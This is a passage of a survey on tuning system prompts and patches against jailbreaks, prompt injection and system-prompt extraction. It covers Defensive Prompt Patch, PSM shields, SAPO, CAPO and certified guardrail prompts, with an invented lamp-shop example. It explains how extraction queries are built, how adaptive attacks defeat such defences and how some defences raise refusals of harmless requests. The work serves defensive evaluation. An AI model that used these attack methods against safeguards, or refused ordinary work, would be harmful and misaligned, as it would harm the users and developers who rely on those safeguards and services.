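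The evidence that a larger pool helps is weak, however. The figure for five candidates comes from three runs, and the difference of 16.3 points is only about 1.6 times its standard error. (The 21.6-point gain in the paper's abstract is relative to GEPA, not the smaller pool.) All of these optimised prompts also did worse than both the starting prompt (62.4%) and a fixed prompt written for arithmetic (70.0%). Singh blames overfitting to the 30 training problems. The paper reports no safety scores for the final prompts, so it doesn't show whether including safety in the front made them safer.

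A front also depends on the accuracy of the scores used to build it. Büssing and colleagues note that a prompt that seemed unbeaten during the search can be worse than another on both objectives when tested on new data. In their experiments this usually made little difference to the quality of the front, but each fully tested prompt had been scored on up to 300 questions. The developer must still choose one prompt from the front, and the exchange rates in the orthography table can help with that choice.

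### Spending a limited test budget

Testing every candidate thoroughly takes a lot of effort, most of it spent on prompts that will be rejected. Büssing and colleagues instead test each new prompt on blocks of 30 questions and stop early if the most similar prompt on the current front beats it. This took about 90 questions per candidate on average, compared with 300 in a version without early stopping.

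Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits*, apply a similar idea to finding the prompt with the highest main score among those that meet a minimum on another score. They treat this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A player has a limited number of coins and wants to find the machine that pays best. Here each prompt is a machine, and testing it on one question uses one coin.

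Their method, GENSEC, works in rounds:

1. It tests the remaining prompts on randomly chosen questions and estimates both scores for each prompt.
2. It ranks the prompts that seem to meet the minimum above those that don't. It orders the ones that pass by their main score, and the ones that fail by how close they are to passing.
3. It drops the prompts at the bottom and spends the next round's tests on the rest, until only one remains.

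Ranking failed prompts by how close they came to the minimum matters because a good prompt can fail an early round by bad luck. If few prompts pass, one that narrowly missed the minimum can be kept and tested further.

The researchers tried this on summarising news articles. The main score measured overlap with a reference summary, and the minimum applied to brevity. With 100 candidate prompts, Gemma 7B as the model and a budget of ten tests per prompt, the basic version of GENSEC scored an average of 0.143, while spreading the tests evenly across the prompts scored only 0.044. A chosen prompt counted as zero if it clearly missed the brevity minimum, so the even spread probably did badly mainly because it often picked such prompts. A version of GENSEC that also learned from similarities between prompts did slightly better, at 0.147.

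None of these experiments measured safety, and the method would need to change before it could be used for that purpose. It accepted prompts that reached 90% of the required minimum score. This tolerance is harmless when the objective is brevity, but a shop that required a safety score of 0.85 could get a prompt that scored only 0.765, which would let up to 23.5% of attacks succeed instead of 15%.

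Rare failures also take more tests to detect. A prompt that gives in to one attack in ten has a 35% chance of surviving ten attacks without a failure, so early rounds can't distinguish it from a much safer prompt. The analysis by Li, Shi and colleagues also implies that the search becomes harder when the best acceptable prompt is only just above the minimum. The invented orthography prompt is an extreme case. Its safety score is 0.855 and the minimum is 0.85, so it would take about 5,000 harmful questions just to reduce the score's standard error to the size of that margin.

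## Defensive Prompt Patch: one method, two models, two different costs

In *Defensive Prompt Patch*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024) searched for a short text, or "patch", that makes a model resist jailbreaks without worsening its answers to harmless questions. They used a weighted sum of these two goals to tune one patch for Llama 2 7B and another for Mistral 7B. Both patches cut the average attack success rate (ASR) to under 4%. The Llama 2 patch did not seem to make ordinary answers worse, but the Mistral patch clearly did.

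The developer's software adds a patch after each user message instead of before the conversation, so a patch is not strictly a system prompt. It otherwise serves the same purpose, and Harbour Lamps could add one to every customer's message with a line of code.

### Scoring an answer before the model writes it

The optimisers in the earlier sections mostly let the model write an answer and then grade it. Xiong and colleagues instead collect the desired answers in advance and calculate how likely the model is to give them. The score of a patch $d$ is

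$$S(d) = \alpha \log P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{hostile request}, d) + \beta \log P(\text{normal answer} \mid \text{harmless request}, d)$$

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words. Suppose the stored refusal to the question about rewiring a lamp is "I cannot help", and the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The product is 0.36, and its logarithm is −1.02. If a new patch raises the probability of "I" to 0.9 and leaves the other two unchanged, the logarithm rises to −0.43 and the patch gets a better score.

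This picks up progress that grading would miss, since a patch can make a refusal more likely without yet changing the answer. The search also needs no judge model. But it rewards one wording, so a model that refuses in other words gets little credit, and a model that starts with the stored refusal might still go on to help. The program also needs the model's probabilities for a text that the program supplies, which a firm that rents its model often can't get.

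In the formula as written, long texts count for more than short ones. If a patch makes every word 10% more likely, the log-probability of a 20-word refusal rises by about 1.9, and that of a 200-word answer by about 19. Equal weights would therefore favour the goal with the longer texts.

The search starts from a hand-written patch, which GPT-4 rewrites into a set of candidates. The program scores them on one hostile and one harmless request and keeps the best. It replaces words with synonyms, favouring words from high-scoring patches, then swaps sentences between patches and has GPT-4 revise some of them. It repeats the process on the resulting set with the next pair of requests. Xiong and colleagues used 100 harmful questions from the AdvBench collection, with refusals written by Llama 2, and 100 harmless questions with stored answers. The formula refers to jailbreaks, but these training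 questions appear to contain none.

### What the patches cost

The researchers tested the patches against six kinds of jailbreak. They measured answer quality by AlpacaEval win rate, which here means the share of ordinary questions on which a judge preferred the model's answer to an older OpenAI model's answer.

They also tested several rival defences. Self-Reminder adds a sentence telling the model to be responsible and not to produce harmful content. Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) adds a nearly gibberish suffix, which *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes as the product of a gradient-based search. The long Goal Prioritization prompt puts harmlessness before helpfulness, gives two worked examples, and asks the model to write down its thoughts before answering.

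| Defence | Llama 2: ASR | Llama 2: win rate | Mistral: ASR | Mistral: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 81.4% | 98.5% | 90.3% |
| RPO | 16.8% | 79.2% | – | – |
| Default system prompt | – | – | 52.7% | 85.0% |
| Self-Reminder | 6.3% | 64.8% | 48.2% | 88.8% |
| DRO | – | – | 28.3% | 85.1% |
| Goal Prioritization | 10.0% | 34.3% | 22.2% | 56.6% |
| Defensive Prompt Patch | 3.8% | 83.0% | 2.0% | 75.1% |

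On Llama 2, the patch has a lower attack success rate (ASR) and a higher win rate than every other option. On Mistral, it has by far the lowest ASR but reduces the win rate by 15 points. Most of that loss comes with the last reduction in ASR. Self-Reminder lowers ASR by 50 points and the win rate by 1.5. Moving from Self-Reminder to DRO, the method of Zheng and colleagues, lowers ASR by another 20 points and the win rate by 3.8, and moving from DRO to the patch lowers ASR by another 26 and the win rate by 10.

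Xiong and colleagues conclude that Mistral has a worse trade-off between defence and usefulness than Llama 2. Their experiment doesn't support this, because they weighted refusal and normal answers differently for the two models. On Llama 2 they set the weight on refusal to $\alpha = 1$ and the weight on normal answers to $\beta = 10$. On Mistral they set $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 1$, because they thought a less cautious model needed a stronger defence. Relative to normal answers, refusal therefore counted 100 times as much on Mistral as on Llama 2. A patch tuned with Mistral's weights would probably have made Llama 2 less useful too.

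Results for the other defences suggest the opposite. Self-Reminder lowered Llama 2's win rate by about 17 points and Mistral's by only 1.5, while Goal Prioritization lowered them by 47 and 34. A model that is already cautious may lose more from another reminder. This happened when Zheng and colleagues gave Llama 2 a safety prompt and it refused more harmless questions. A fair comparison of the two models would require running the search with several weights on each.

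It is also doubtful that the patch makes Llama 2 more resistant to jailbreaks without lowering its win rate. Xiong and colleagues ran the search from three starting texts, and the table shows the patch with the highest win rate. The other two had win rates of 74.6% and 70.7%, with ASRs of 4.3% and 2.5%. The three win rates averaged 76.1%, about five points below the model without a defence. A developer who ran the search once should therefore have expected some loss on Llama 2 as well, though less than on Mistral.

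Longer answers might explain part of the best patch's high win rate. When the researchers raised the length setting for Llama 2's answers from 300 to 1,000, its win rate without a defence rose from 70.8% to 81.4%. The best patch includes a request for "a thorough response", which could lengthen the answers and raise the win rate without making the answers more correct.

All these comparisons leave out the developer's own system prompt. Xiong and colleagues removed system prompts from their tests after finding that a default one lowered Llama 2's win rate from 81.4% to 64.4%. Harbour Lamps needs its instructions about returns, and the results don't show how well a patch works when added to them.

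### Two odd winning texts

The winning patch for Llama 2 was "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question." The one for Mistral was "Begin the reply with 'I'm sorry' if the client's query relates to defective components."

Neither mentions harm. The search seems to have replaced words with synonyms one at a time, such as "furnish" for "provide" and "client" for "user". "Defective components" may once have been something like "harmful content", though Xiong and colleagues don't trace its history. The search could change the meaning as long as the probabilities improved.

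The apology in the Mistral patch is easier to explain. The search gave a high score to anything that made a stored refusal more likely, and many refusals begin with an apology. The instruction would be a problem at Harbour Lamps, because a customer who reports a faulty switch really is asking about a defective component, and a model that begins with "I'm sorry" may go on to refuse.

The apology could also have made the patch look safer than it was. For most attacks, Xiong and colleagues identified refusals by searching for set phrases. For three of the attacks, the list includes "I'm sorry" and common expressions such as "never" and "is not". An answer that apologised and then gave the harmful instructions would count as safe. Nobody has published results from regrading these answers with a judge model, so the size of the error is unknown.

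These texts suggest that the search fitted the patches to quirks of each model and of the stored answers. This is a kind of overfitting, but the Mistral patch still worked on questions it wasn't trained on. On a separate set of jailbreaks with different harmful questions, it cut the ASR from 41% to 1%, the same result as Goal Prioritization. Llama 2 withstood all of those jailbreaks without any defence, so the test can't show whether its patch also works on new questions. The researchers didn't try either patch on the other model, a test that would have shown how much the results depend on each model's quirks.

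Xiong and colleagues regarded both texts as fluent and relevant to safety, and presented readability as an advantage of the method. As evidence, they reported perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is. The Llama 2 patch was far more predictable than RPO's suffix, with a perplexity of 57 against 8,781. But a predictable sentence can still have an effect that its meaning doesn't explain. A developer who read the Llama 2 patch would not guess that it was a defence, and so couldn't judge when it might fail. In the abstract of the published version, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) no longer call the patches interpretable.

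### Attacks adapted to the patch

The ASRs in the table come from fixed attacks, which the researchers prepared against the models without any defence. They then ran adaptive attacks, in which the attacker includes the defence while searching for a jailbreak. Under these attacks, the average ASR with the patch rose from 3.8% to 15.9% on Llama 2 and from 2.0% to 46.9% on Mistral.

Those averages cover somewhat different sets of attacks, so a fairer comparison uses only the attacks that appear in both tests, of which there are three for Llama 2 and five for Mistral.

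| Model | No defence | Patch, fixed attacks | Patch, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62.7% | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.4% | 2.4% | 50.7% |

The patch still helped against an attacker who knew about it. On Mistral, though, about half of the attacks succeeded, and the patch had lowered the model's win rate by 15 points. Knowing the defence helped attackers against the rival methods too. On Llama 2, the average adaptive ASR was 24.1% for Self-Reminder, 34.6% for Goal Prioritization and 52.6% for RPO.

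Many fixed attacks are fragile, so testing against them can make a defence look better than it is. A GCG string, for example, is tuned to one exact input. Adding any sentence after it may break the attack, even if the sentence doesn't make the model more careful. This might explain how a polite request for a thorough answer could protect Llama 2. The study didn't test an ordinary sentence such as "Please reply below", which would have shown how much of the protection comes from simply changing the input.

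RPO shows that results against fixed attacks can be misleading. It cut GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from 55% to 19%, but the rate was 92% when the attack took RPO's suffix into account. The 55% is a fair comparison because the researchers had prepared that attack against the undefended model, so an attacker who knew about the suffix did better against the defended model than against the undefended one.

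The patch's position also mattered. When Xiong and colleagues tuned patches to go before the user's message, GCG's average success rate rose from 13% with fixed attacks to 57% with adaptive ones. The undefended rate was 55%, so these patches gave no protection against adaptive attacks. With patches tuned to go after the message, the adaptive rate was 15%. A system prompt also comes before the message, so a defence tuned as a suffix may lose much of its effect if a developer moves it there. This result covers one attack on one old model, but it fits the finding in *Instruction Capacity* that repeating an instruction at the end of a prompt often restores compliance.

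*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that an attacker who reads each reply and revises the next attempt can learn where a defence fails. A fixed list of attacks doesn't adapt in this way, so a prompt optimiser can find wording that blocks every attack on it but not a new variation.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) later found the same weakness in many kinds of defence. Its adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 recent jailbreak and prompt injection defences it tested, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Those attackers used considerable resources on each defence. By contrast, one of the adaptive attacks on the Mistral patch gave the attacking model only five parallel conversations of five attempts each, and it still succeeded 84% of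 the time. A more determined attacker would probably do better against both patches.

For indirect prompt injection, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences with low attack success rates on fixed attacks had rates of up to 50% on adaptive ones. The adaptive tests used 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable.

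A failed adaptive attack is also weak evidence of robustness. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist prompt injection, tested an attack that learns from its successes. Against most of the defended models, the attack never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper rightly does not count this result as robustness.

### A student's evolved rule and a vendor's leaderboard

Two projects from 2026 test automatically tuned defences on far more models. In a master's thesis, *A Novel Defense Method against Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*, Kaška (2026) evolved a rule that inserts special characters into the user's text before the model receives it, to disrupt the structure of a jailbreak while leaving a harmless question understandable. The rule contains no instruction, so it isn't a prompt in the usual sense, but its effect makes it more plausible that the patches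 succeeded partly by breaking fragile attacks.

*Evolving Robust Defenses*, a shorter account by Kaška, reports tests on 33 open-weight models with 22 kinds of jailbreak. A judge model rated each answer from 0 (refusal) to 10 (full compliance). The average fell from 6.65 to 4.49. The share of answers rated 8 to 10 fell from 49.8% to 26.9%, while the share rated 0 to 2 rose from 6.1% to 50.1%, so much of the gain came from half-compliant answers becoming refusals or near-refusals. The share of harmless questions that got a normal response stayed within 1.1 percentage points of the undefended rate, at 87.8%.

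The loss on harmless questions was small even though the search didn't use any. The search score rewarded lower compliance with harmful requests and penalised only the length of the inserted text. Perhaps limiting how much the rule may change the text is enough to preserve the quality of answers to harmless questions, at least when the rule can't tell the model to refuse.

Kaška also compared the rule with three other defences, using the equally weighted sum of the fall in harmful compliance and the change in the score for harmless questions. The rule came first in 73.4% of the combinations of model and attack, and Goal Prioritization in 3.0%. These percentages don't show how large the margins were. The same judge guided the search and graded the final answers, so the rule may have benefited from the judge's mistakes. Kaška states that the work includes no adaptive attacks. The rule always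 makes the same changes, so an attacker who discovered it could easily test jailbreaks against it.

The other project tunes actual system prompts. MEGA Security, which makes a tool for hardening prompts, published a leaderboard of eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in three roles such as customer support. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each system prompt up to five times. The tool accepted a new prompt only if it blocked at least as many attacks in the tuning set, did not do much worse on a separate scoring set, and kept false refusals within a limit. According to MEGA Security, the rewriting model never saw the attacks in the scoring set.

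The attacks included jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract personal data or the system prompt. Across all four types, the share blocked rose from 50% to 100% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 91% to 100% for Opus 4.7. For jailbreaks alone, it rose from 67% to 82% for GPT-5.4 mini. After tuning, GPT-5.5 blocked more attacks (97%, up from 83%) and its false refusals fell from 27% to zero, whereas the usual shift is towards refusal. Both can improve together in principle, because a system prompt can tell a model which information is confidential, and the model may have no other way of knowing.

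However, there are strong reasons to doubt these numbers. The company was testing its own product, and its description contains errors. It reports that every model blocked all attempts to extract the system prompt after tuning, but its own table shows 79% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The tool accepted or rejected prompts using the same test set that produced the final scores, and the attacks were not adapted to the tuned prompts. False refusals were measured on only 16 harmless requests per role, and a prompt that refuses one such request in ten has a 19% chance of passing all 16. The leaderboard also has no task score, so a new prompt could have made the support assistant worse at resolving customers' problems without lowering its score.

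## Setting a minimum level: Prompt Sensitivity Minimization and SAPO

Harbour Lamps could set a minimum level on either score and improve the other. With Prompt Sensitivity Minimization (PSM), it would require the assistant to stay about as useful as it is now and look for the wording that leaks least. With a system called SAPO, it would limit how many attacks succeed, for example to at most 5%, and look for the wording that answers the most customers correctly.

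Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, wrote for developers who rent a model and want to keep its system prompt secret. Their method leaves the original prompt $P$ unchanged and searches for a short text $S$, a "shield", to add at the end of it:

$$\min_S L(P \oplus S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(P \oplus S) \ge \tau$$

Here $\oplus$ joins two texts, $L$ measures leakage, $U$ measures usefulness on ordinary questions, and $\tau$ is the minimum level of usefulness. The safety score therefore measures only secrecy, not the refusal of harmful requests.

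### Measuring the worst leak

The search tests each shield against 50 attack queries. Each query combines a distraction, an order to repeat the system prompt, and a request to format it, for example as Python code. For each answer, the program finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the system prompt and the answer, even with other words in between. The score for attack $a$, written $r_a$, is the length of this series divided by the length of the system prompt, so a complete copy scores 1.

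An attacker needs to succeed only once, so the natural measure of leakage is the largest $r_a$. But this gives a search little to work with, because a shield that stops 49 of the 50 attacks scores the same as one that stops none. Jawad and Brunel therefore use a smooth approximation:

$$L = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{a} e^{\beta r_a}, \qquad \beta = 10$$

The largest leak still affects $L$ the most, but the others have a small effect. If all 50 attacks recover the whole prompt, $L$ is 1.39. If one recovers the whole prompt and the other 49 recover nothing, $L$ is 1.00. If none recovers anything, $L$ is 0.39, the lowest possible value.

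The search can stop early once $L$ falls below 0.65 and usefulness is high enough. That target is lenient because one attack could still recover 64% of the prompt's words if the other 49 attacks recovered nothing.

Counting words also works badly for a prompt with one valuable secret. The Harbour Lamps prompt has 33 words, and the answer "The discount code is BRIGHT20" shares four of them in the right order, so its leakage score is only 0.12 even though the attacker now has the code. The shop would need a separate test for whether BRIGHT20 appears in the answer.

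### A penalty for lost usefulness

To measure usefulness, Jawad and Brunel had GPT-4o write reference answers to ordinary questions that suit each system prompt. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, then compares answers:

$$U = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\text{sim}(t_i, g_i)}{\text{sim}(b_i, g_i)}$$

For question $i$, $g_i$ is the reference answer, $b_i$ is the model's answer with the original prompt, and $t_i$ is its answer with the shield. If $b_i$ has a similarity of 0.80 to $g_i$ and $t_i$ has a similarity of 0.72, the ratio is 0.72/0.80 = 0.90.

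A penalty function combines the two measures into one number, and lower is better:

$$\text{fitness}(S) = L(P \oplus S) + \lambda \max(0,\ \tau - U(P \oplus S))$$

Jawad and Brunel set $\lambda = 100$ and $\tau = 0.9$, so a shield with a usefulness of 0.88 falls 0.02 short of the minimum and incurs a penalty of 2. Leakage can vary only between 0.39 and 1.39, so no reduction in leakage can offset that penalty. A shield that leaks everything at a usefulness of 0.90 has a total of 1.39 (leakage plus penalty), which is lower, and therefore better, than the 2.39 for a shield that leaks nothing at 0.88.

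Prompt Sensitivity Minimization describes the 0.9 minimum as a hard constraint, which is nearly true. A shield with a usefulness of 0.895 incurs a penalty of only 0.5, so it could still be selected if it leaks much less than the others. Usefulness above 0.9 doesn't improve the score. A shield at 0.90 will therefore be chosen over one at 1.00 if it leaks slightly less, so the search can give up a tenth of the measured usefulness for a small reduction in leakage.

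GPT-4o-mini writes the shields, five at a time for up to ten rounds. In each new round it receives the ten best so far with their scores. A penalty helps because it also ranks the shields that fail. A shield at 0.85 gets a penalty of 5 and one at 0.60 gets a penalty of 30, so the scores show which is closer to being acceptable.

Without such a ranking, a search can stall. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran three optimisers under a rule that scored any answer zero if it broke one of the prompt's requirements, such as its output format. With the starting prompt, answers broke the format requirement on more than 90% of questions, so nearly all of them scored zero. MIPROv2 returned the starting prompt in all six of its question-answering runs. The other two optimisers, which also passed the violations to the rewriting model as written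 feedback, made progress.

### Results on three GPT models

Jawad and Brunel tested shields on 60 system prompts, half of them written like the prompts in real applications. The attacks came from four sets that the search had not used. The table covers the application-style prompts and two of those sets. Raccoon is a collection of 59 extraction attacks, and the translated version also asks for the answer in a particular language, such as Portuguese. The percentages are attack success rates, measured with a judge model.

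| Defence | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raccoon: none | 42% | 59% | 27% |
| Raccoon: one-sentence rule | 28% | 51% | 11% |
| Raccoon: word filter | 18% | 3% | 5% |
| Raccoon: shield | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| Translated: none | 35% | 59% | 17% |
| Translated: word filter | 32% | 48% | 11% |
| Translated: shield | 9% | 6% | 3% |

The one-sentence rule tells the model not to reveal or describe its instructions. The word filter blocks any answer that repeats five consecutive words of the prompt, so it does well against copying and badly against translation. The shields worked well against both. Their worst result on any attack set was 13%, when users politely asked GPT-5-mini for its instructions. Without a defence, that figure was 54%.

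The results for GPT-5-mini are the most encouraging. Without a defence, it copied its prompt word for word only 2% of the time under Raccoon, but the judge found a paraphrase in 42% of cases. The shields cut paraphrased leaks to 8%, even though the search measured only shared words. They seem to have made the model decline to discuss its instructions, not just avoid certain words.

However, the judge was to count an answer as a leak only if it preserved the prompt's full meaning, so an answer that revealed only BRIGHT20 would count as a success for the defence. The attacks were also fixed rather than adapted to the shields. Xiong and colleagues' patches looked similarly strong until the team ran adaptive attacks. A shield has the further disadvantage of coming before the user's message. On a later poster, Jawad and Brunel leave jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks to future work.

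### Would embedding similarity reveal a wrong answer?

The shields did not appear to reduce average usefulness, which ranged from 99.7% to 114.8% of the original across the three models and two groups of prompts. But this measures whether answers resemble GPT-4o's, not whether they are correct.

Suppose a shield makes the Harbour Lamps assistant say that the 30-day return period starts on the day of the order, but in the reference answer, it starts on the day of delivery. The two sentences share their topic and nearly all their words, so an embedding model will probably give them very similar lists of numbers. The ratio would stay close to 1 even though the customer gets wrong information. Conversely, a correct answer in an unusual style could lose points.

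Averaging also hides failures. If a shield made the assistant refuse one customer in ten, and each refusal had a ratio of 0.3 while all other answers stayed at 1, the average would be 0.93, well above the minimum.

The 114.8% figure for GPT-4.1-mini on one group of prompts suggests another problem, since text meant to hide instructions is unlikely to make answers 15% better. Because $U$ averages ratios, a question whose original answer had a very low similarity can dominate it. If the similarity rose from 0.2 to 0.8 on one question in twenty and didn't change on the rest, $U$ would be 1.15. Large gains like this could hide losses on other questions.

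Embedding similarity would detect a shield that makes the model refuse everything or change the subject. The shop's 40 customer questions with right answers already provide a better measure of accuracy, and it could put the share of correct answers into the same penalty function.

### SAPO: a minimum on the security side

*SAPO*, by Boateng, Johnson and colleagues (2026), several of them from Microsoft, maximises task accuracy subject to a security condition. (An unrelated optimiser in *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026), which rewrites prompts segment by segment, is also called SAPO.) The only public account of the paper found in searches is the abstract on the conference's website, which contains no formulas, prompts or scores for individual tasks.

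SAPO divides the work among four agents under a central coordinator. The first writes candidate prompts, the second tests them against attacks, and the third measures accuracy. The fourth, a critic, combines the others' feedback and changes the weights on the objectives between rounds. For instance, if the prompts in one round were accurate but easy to attack, the critic could give security more weight in the next.

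SAPO sets a minimum for security and another for the overall score. Prompts above both are "favored for selection", which may not mean that the rest are excluded. If favoured prompts only get a bonus, a very accurate prompt below the security minimum could still be selected. Unlike PSM's formula, SAPO's abstract doesn't specify exactly how large such an exception can be.

Boateng and colleagues tested SAPO on six tasks from Instruction Induction and BIG-Bench Hard, using attacks from HarmBench. They report perfect security scores and a combined accuracy at least 2.6% higher than methods that optimise only for accuracy.

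The security condition itself can't explain that lead, because the most accurate prompt that meets a condition can never be more accurate than the most accurate prompt overall. The lead must come from a better search, perhaps because SAPO's critic gives useful feedback or because SAPO tried more prompts, or from luck. Running SAPO without the security agent would show how much accuracy is lost by requiring security. Without that comparison, the result shows that a constrained search can beat some unconstrained ones, but it shows little about the trade-off.

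SAPO's perfect security scores also need careful interpretation. Sinha and colleagues drew their six tasks from the same two collections as SAPO's, and one of their baselines, optimised only for accuracy, had a perfect safety score on the task of picking out animals. If SAPO's tasks are as narrow as that one, high scores may be easy to get. The strength of the result also depends on how many attacks there were and whether they were HarmBench's plain requests or jailbreaks built from them. No successes in 410 attempts would rule out a true success rate above about 0.7% for attacks of the same kind, but none in 50 would leave rates of up to 6% plausible.

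### How weights can adapt during a search

A system from another Microsoft group shows in detail how reweighting can work. Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, maximise a task score $R(p)$ while keeping several costs $C_i(p)$, such as the ASR or the rate of false refusals, below limits $\tau_i$. (Their program is not related to MO-CAPO.) In each round it ranks prompts by

$$J(p) = R(p) - \sum_i \lambda_i\,(C_i(p) - \tau_i)$$

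It then adjusts every weight $\lambda_i$ according to how far the best-ranked prompts are from the limit:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \lambda_i + 4\,(C_i - \tau_i)$$

Each weight starts at 1, and the program keeps it between 0 and 10. The program also gives the weights to the rewriting model to indicate which problem to work on first.

Suppose Harbour Lamps allows an ASR of at most 5%. Prompt B answers 84% of questions correctly and has an ASR of 12%. A more cautious prompt, D, answers 75% correctly and has an ASR of 4%. With a weight of 1, B scores $0.84 - 0.07 = 0.77$ and D scores $0.75 + 0.01 = 0.76$, so B ranks first. But B's ASR exceeds the limit by 0.07, so the weight rises to 1.28. D then ranks first, with a score of 0.763 to B's 0.750.

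D is 0.01 below the limit, so the weight then falls by 0.04 a round. After four rounds it reaches 1.12, and B is back in first place. If the search stopped there and returned the top-ranked prompt, that prompt would break the shop's limit. The last step should therefore be a check against the limit. The ranking within a round is also still a weighted sum, so it can't put a prompt from the dent in a Pareto front first, whereas PSM's penalty can.

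Even so, the method worked well in tests. Dong and colleagues tuned customer service agents in three fields with two models, under limits on tool calls, transfers to a human and prompt length. CAPO met every limit in all six combinations of field and model. Two optimisers with fixed equal weights each met every limit in one combination, and an optimiser with Pareto ranking did so in none. A prompt can be on the Pareto front and still break every limit, because the ranking doesn't take the limits into account.

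Meeting the limits sometimes cost accuracy. Dong and colleagues write that CAPO's best acceptable prompt matched or beat the starting prompt everywhere, but their own table shows 45% against 55% for GPT-5.1 on airline tasks. (That is nine tasks out of 20 against eleven, and the starting prompt broke two of the limits.)

The chatbot test is closer to the lamp shop's problem. The task was school mathematics. Compliance with plain harmful requests was limited to 5% and false refusals to 12%, and there were also limits on long answers and on mistakes in counting letters. With the starting prompt, the chatbot solved 93.0% of the problems but refused too many harmless requests and wrote overlong answers. Two versions of CAPO met all the limits, with accuracies of 92.2% and 89.8%. The three other methods exceeded only the limit on false refusals, one of them by a single question (16 refusals in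 128, against a limit of 15). The gap between passing and failing was therefore small, though CAPO's two versions had only 13 and 10 false refusals.

The more accurate version complied with four of 128 harmful requests, up from one. That was within the limit, so the search did not reject this version. If the shop wants no loss of safety, it has to set the limit at the current level and allow for noise.

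### Who sets the level, and on which attacks

By setting a minimum level for a score, the developer specifies directly what result is acceptable. The minimum keeps its meaning if somebody rescales the scores or adds candidate prompts, and an outsider can check whether a prompt meets it. A weight instead sets how much of one score the developer will trade for another, and the result depends on which prompts the search finds.

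When the complete Pareto front is known, it makes no difference which score has the minimum. On the orthography task, requiring a task score of 0.64 and maximising safety selects the same prompt as requiring a safety score of 0.90 and maximising accuracy. The choice matters in practice because developers set the minimum before they know the front, and the search will let that score fall to the minimum if this improves the other. A shop can set a minimum on usefulness if it knows how much service it can give up, or a limit on attacks if it knows how much harm it can tolerate.

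Researchers have used both. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), which studies the software around agents, minimises security risk subject to a usefulness requirement, so that disabling useful behaviour doesn't count as making the system safer. *MAS-Guard* (2026) tunes prompts for models that screen messages, and accepts a new prompt only if it wrongly flags at most 1% of harmless messages.

These thresholds often have little justification. Jawad and Brunel offer 0.9 as an example and don't derive it from any estimate of harm. Dong and colleagues set their limits relative to the starting prompt's measured costs, and *SPEAR* (2026), another prompt optimiser, can automatically set a minimum for a second score from the starting prompt. Using the starting prompt as the standard is convenient, but if a quarter of attacks succeed at Harbour Lamps today, the new limit would allow about a quarter to keep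 succeeding.

A minimum level that is too strict can rule out real improvements. Han and Kim also tried a filter that accepted a new prompt only if it broke none of the stated requirements more often than the starting prompt did. On one question-answering task, the filter rejected all 21 candidates, which left accuracy at about 19% instead of the 41% to 54% that the optimisers had reached. In three runs, the starting prompt itself failed the filter by one or two questions when they tested it again. Most of the candidates' violations occurred because the model reasoned first and reached the cap on answer length before answering. They disappeared when Han and Kim raised the cap. The requirements concerned format, citations and similar matters, but a safety limit would be just as exposed to noise and faults in the test.

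Some of the noise can be managed. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) sets the minimum on safety instead, for models that block or allow messages. Its programs maximise the share of harmless messages allowed, subject to a limit on missed attacks that must hold with 90% confidence. If no prompt meets that limit, they return none.

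The simpler program, CPS, generates 20 prompts and then tests them on new examples. It requires stronger evidence when there are more candidates, to guard against lucky passes. A single prompt would have to catch 22 attacks without a miss to certify a 10% limit on missed attacks, but with 20 candidates, each prompt has to catch 51. CPS found no acceptable prompt in four of twelve prompt injection tests. A second program, CRISP, found one in all twelve by repeatedly rewriting prompts in response to their test results, while restricting how much it learns from the certification examples.

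Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the final test, but some blocked many harmless messages. With GPT-4o-mini on indirect prompt injections, CRISP's prompt for a 20% limit on missed attacks allowed 86% of harmless messages. Its prompt for a 10% limit missed only 2% of attacks but allowed only 58% of harmless messages. CPS found a prompt for the same 10% limit that allowed 84%, so most of CRISP's drop came from its search rather than from an unavoidable conflict between the two scores.

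The guarantee covers only new attacks drawn from the same source as the test examples. Jawad and colleagues state that it doesn't extend to adaptive attackers or a changing mix of attacks. When they let an attacker try up to 100 variations of each injection, CRISP's strict prompt still missed at most 7%, while a prompt from GEPA missed 80%. But the strict prompt also blocks 42% of harmless messages.

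## Tuning the prompt together with the software around it

A fixed system prompt is the same for every request, but the software around the model can treat requests differently. It can block an answer before the customer sees it, keep private data such as BRIGHT20 out of the model's input, or use one model call to judge a request and another to answer it.

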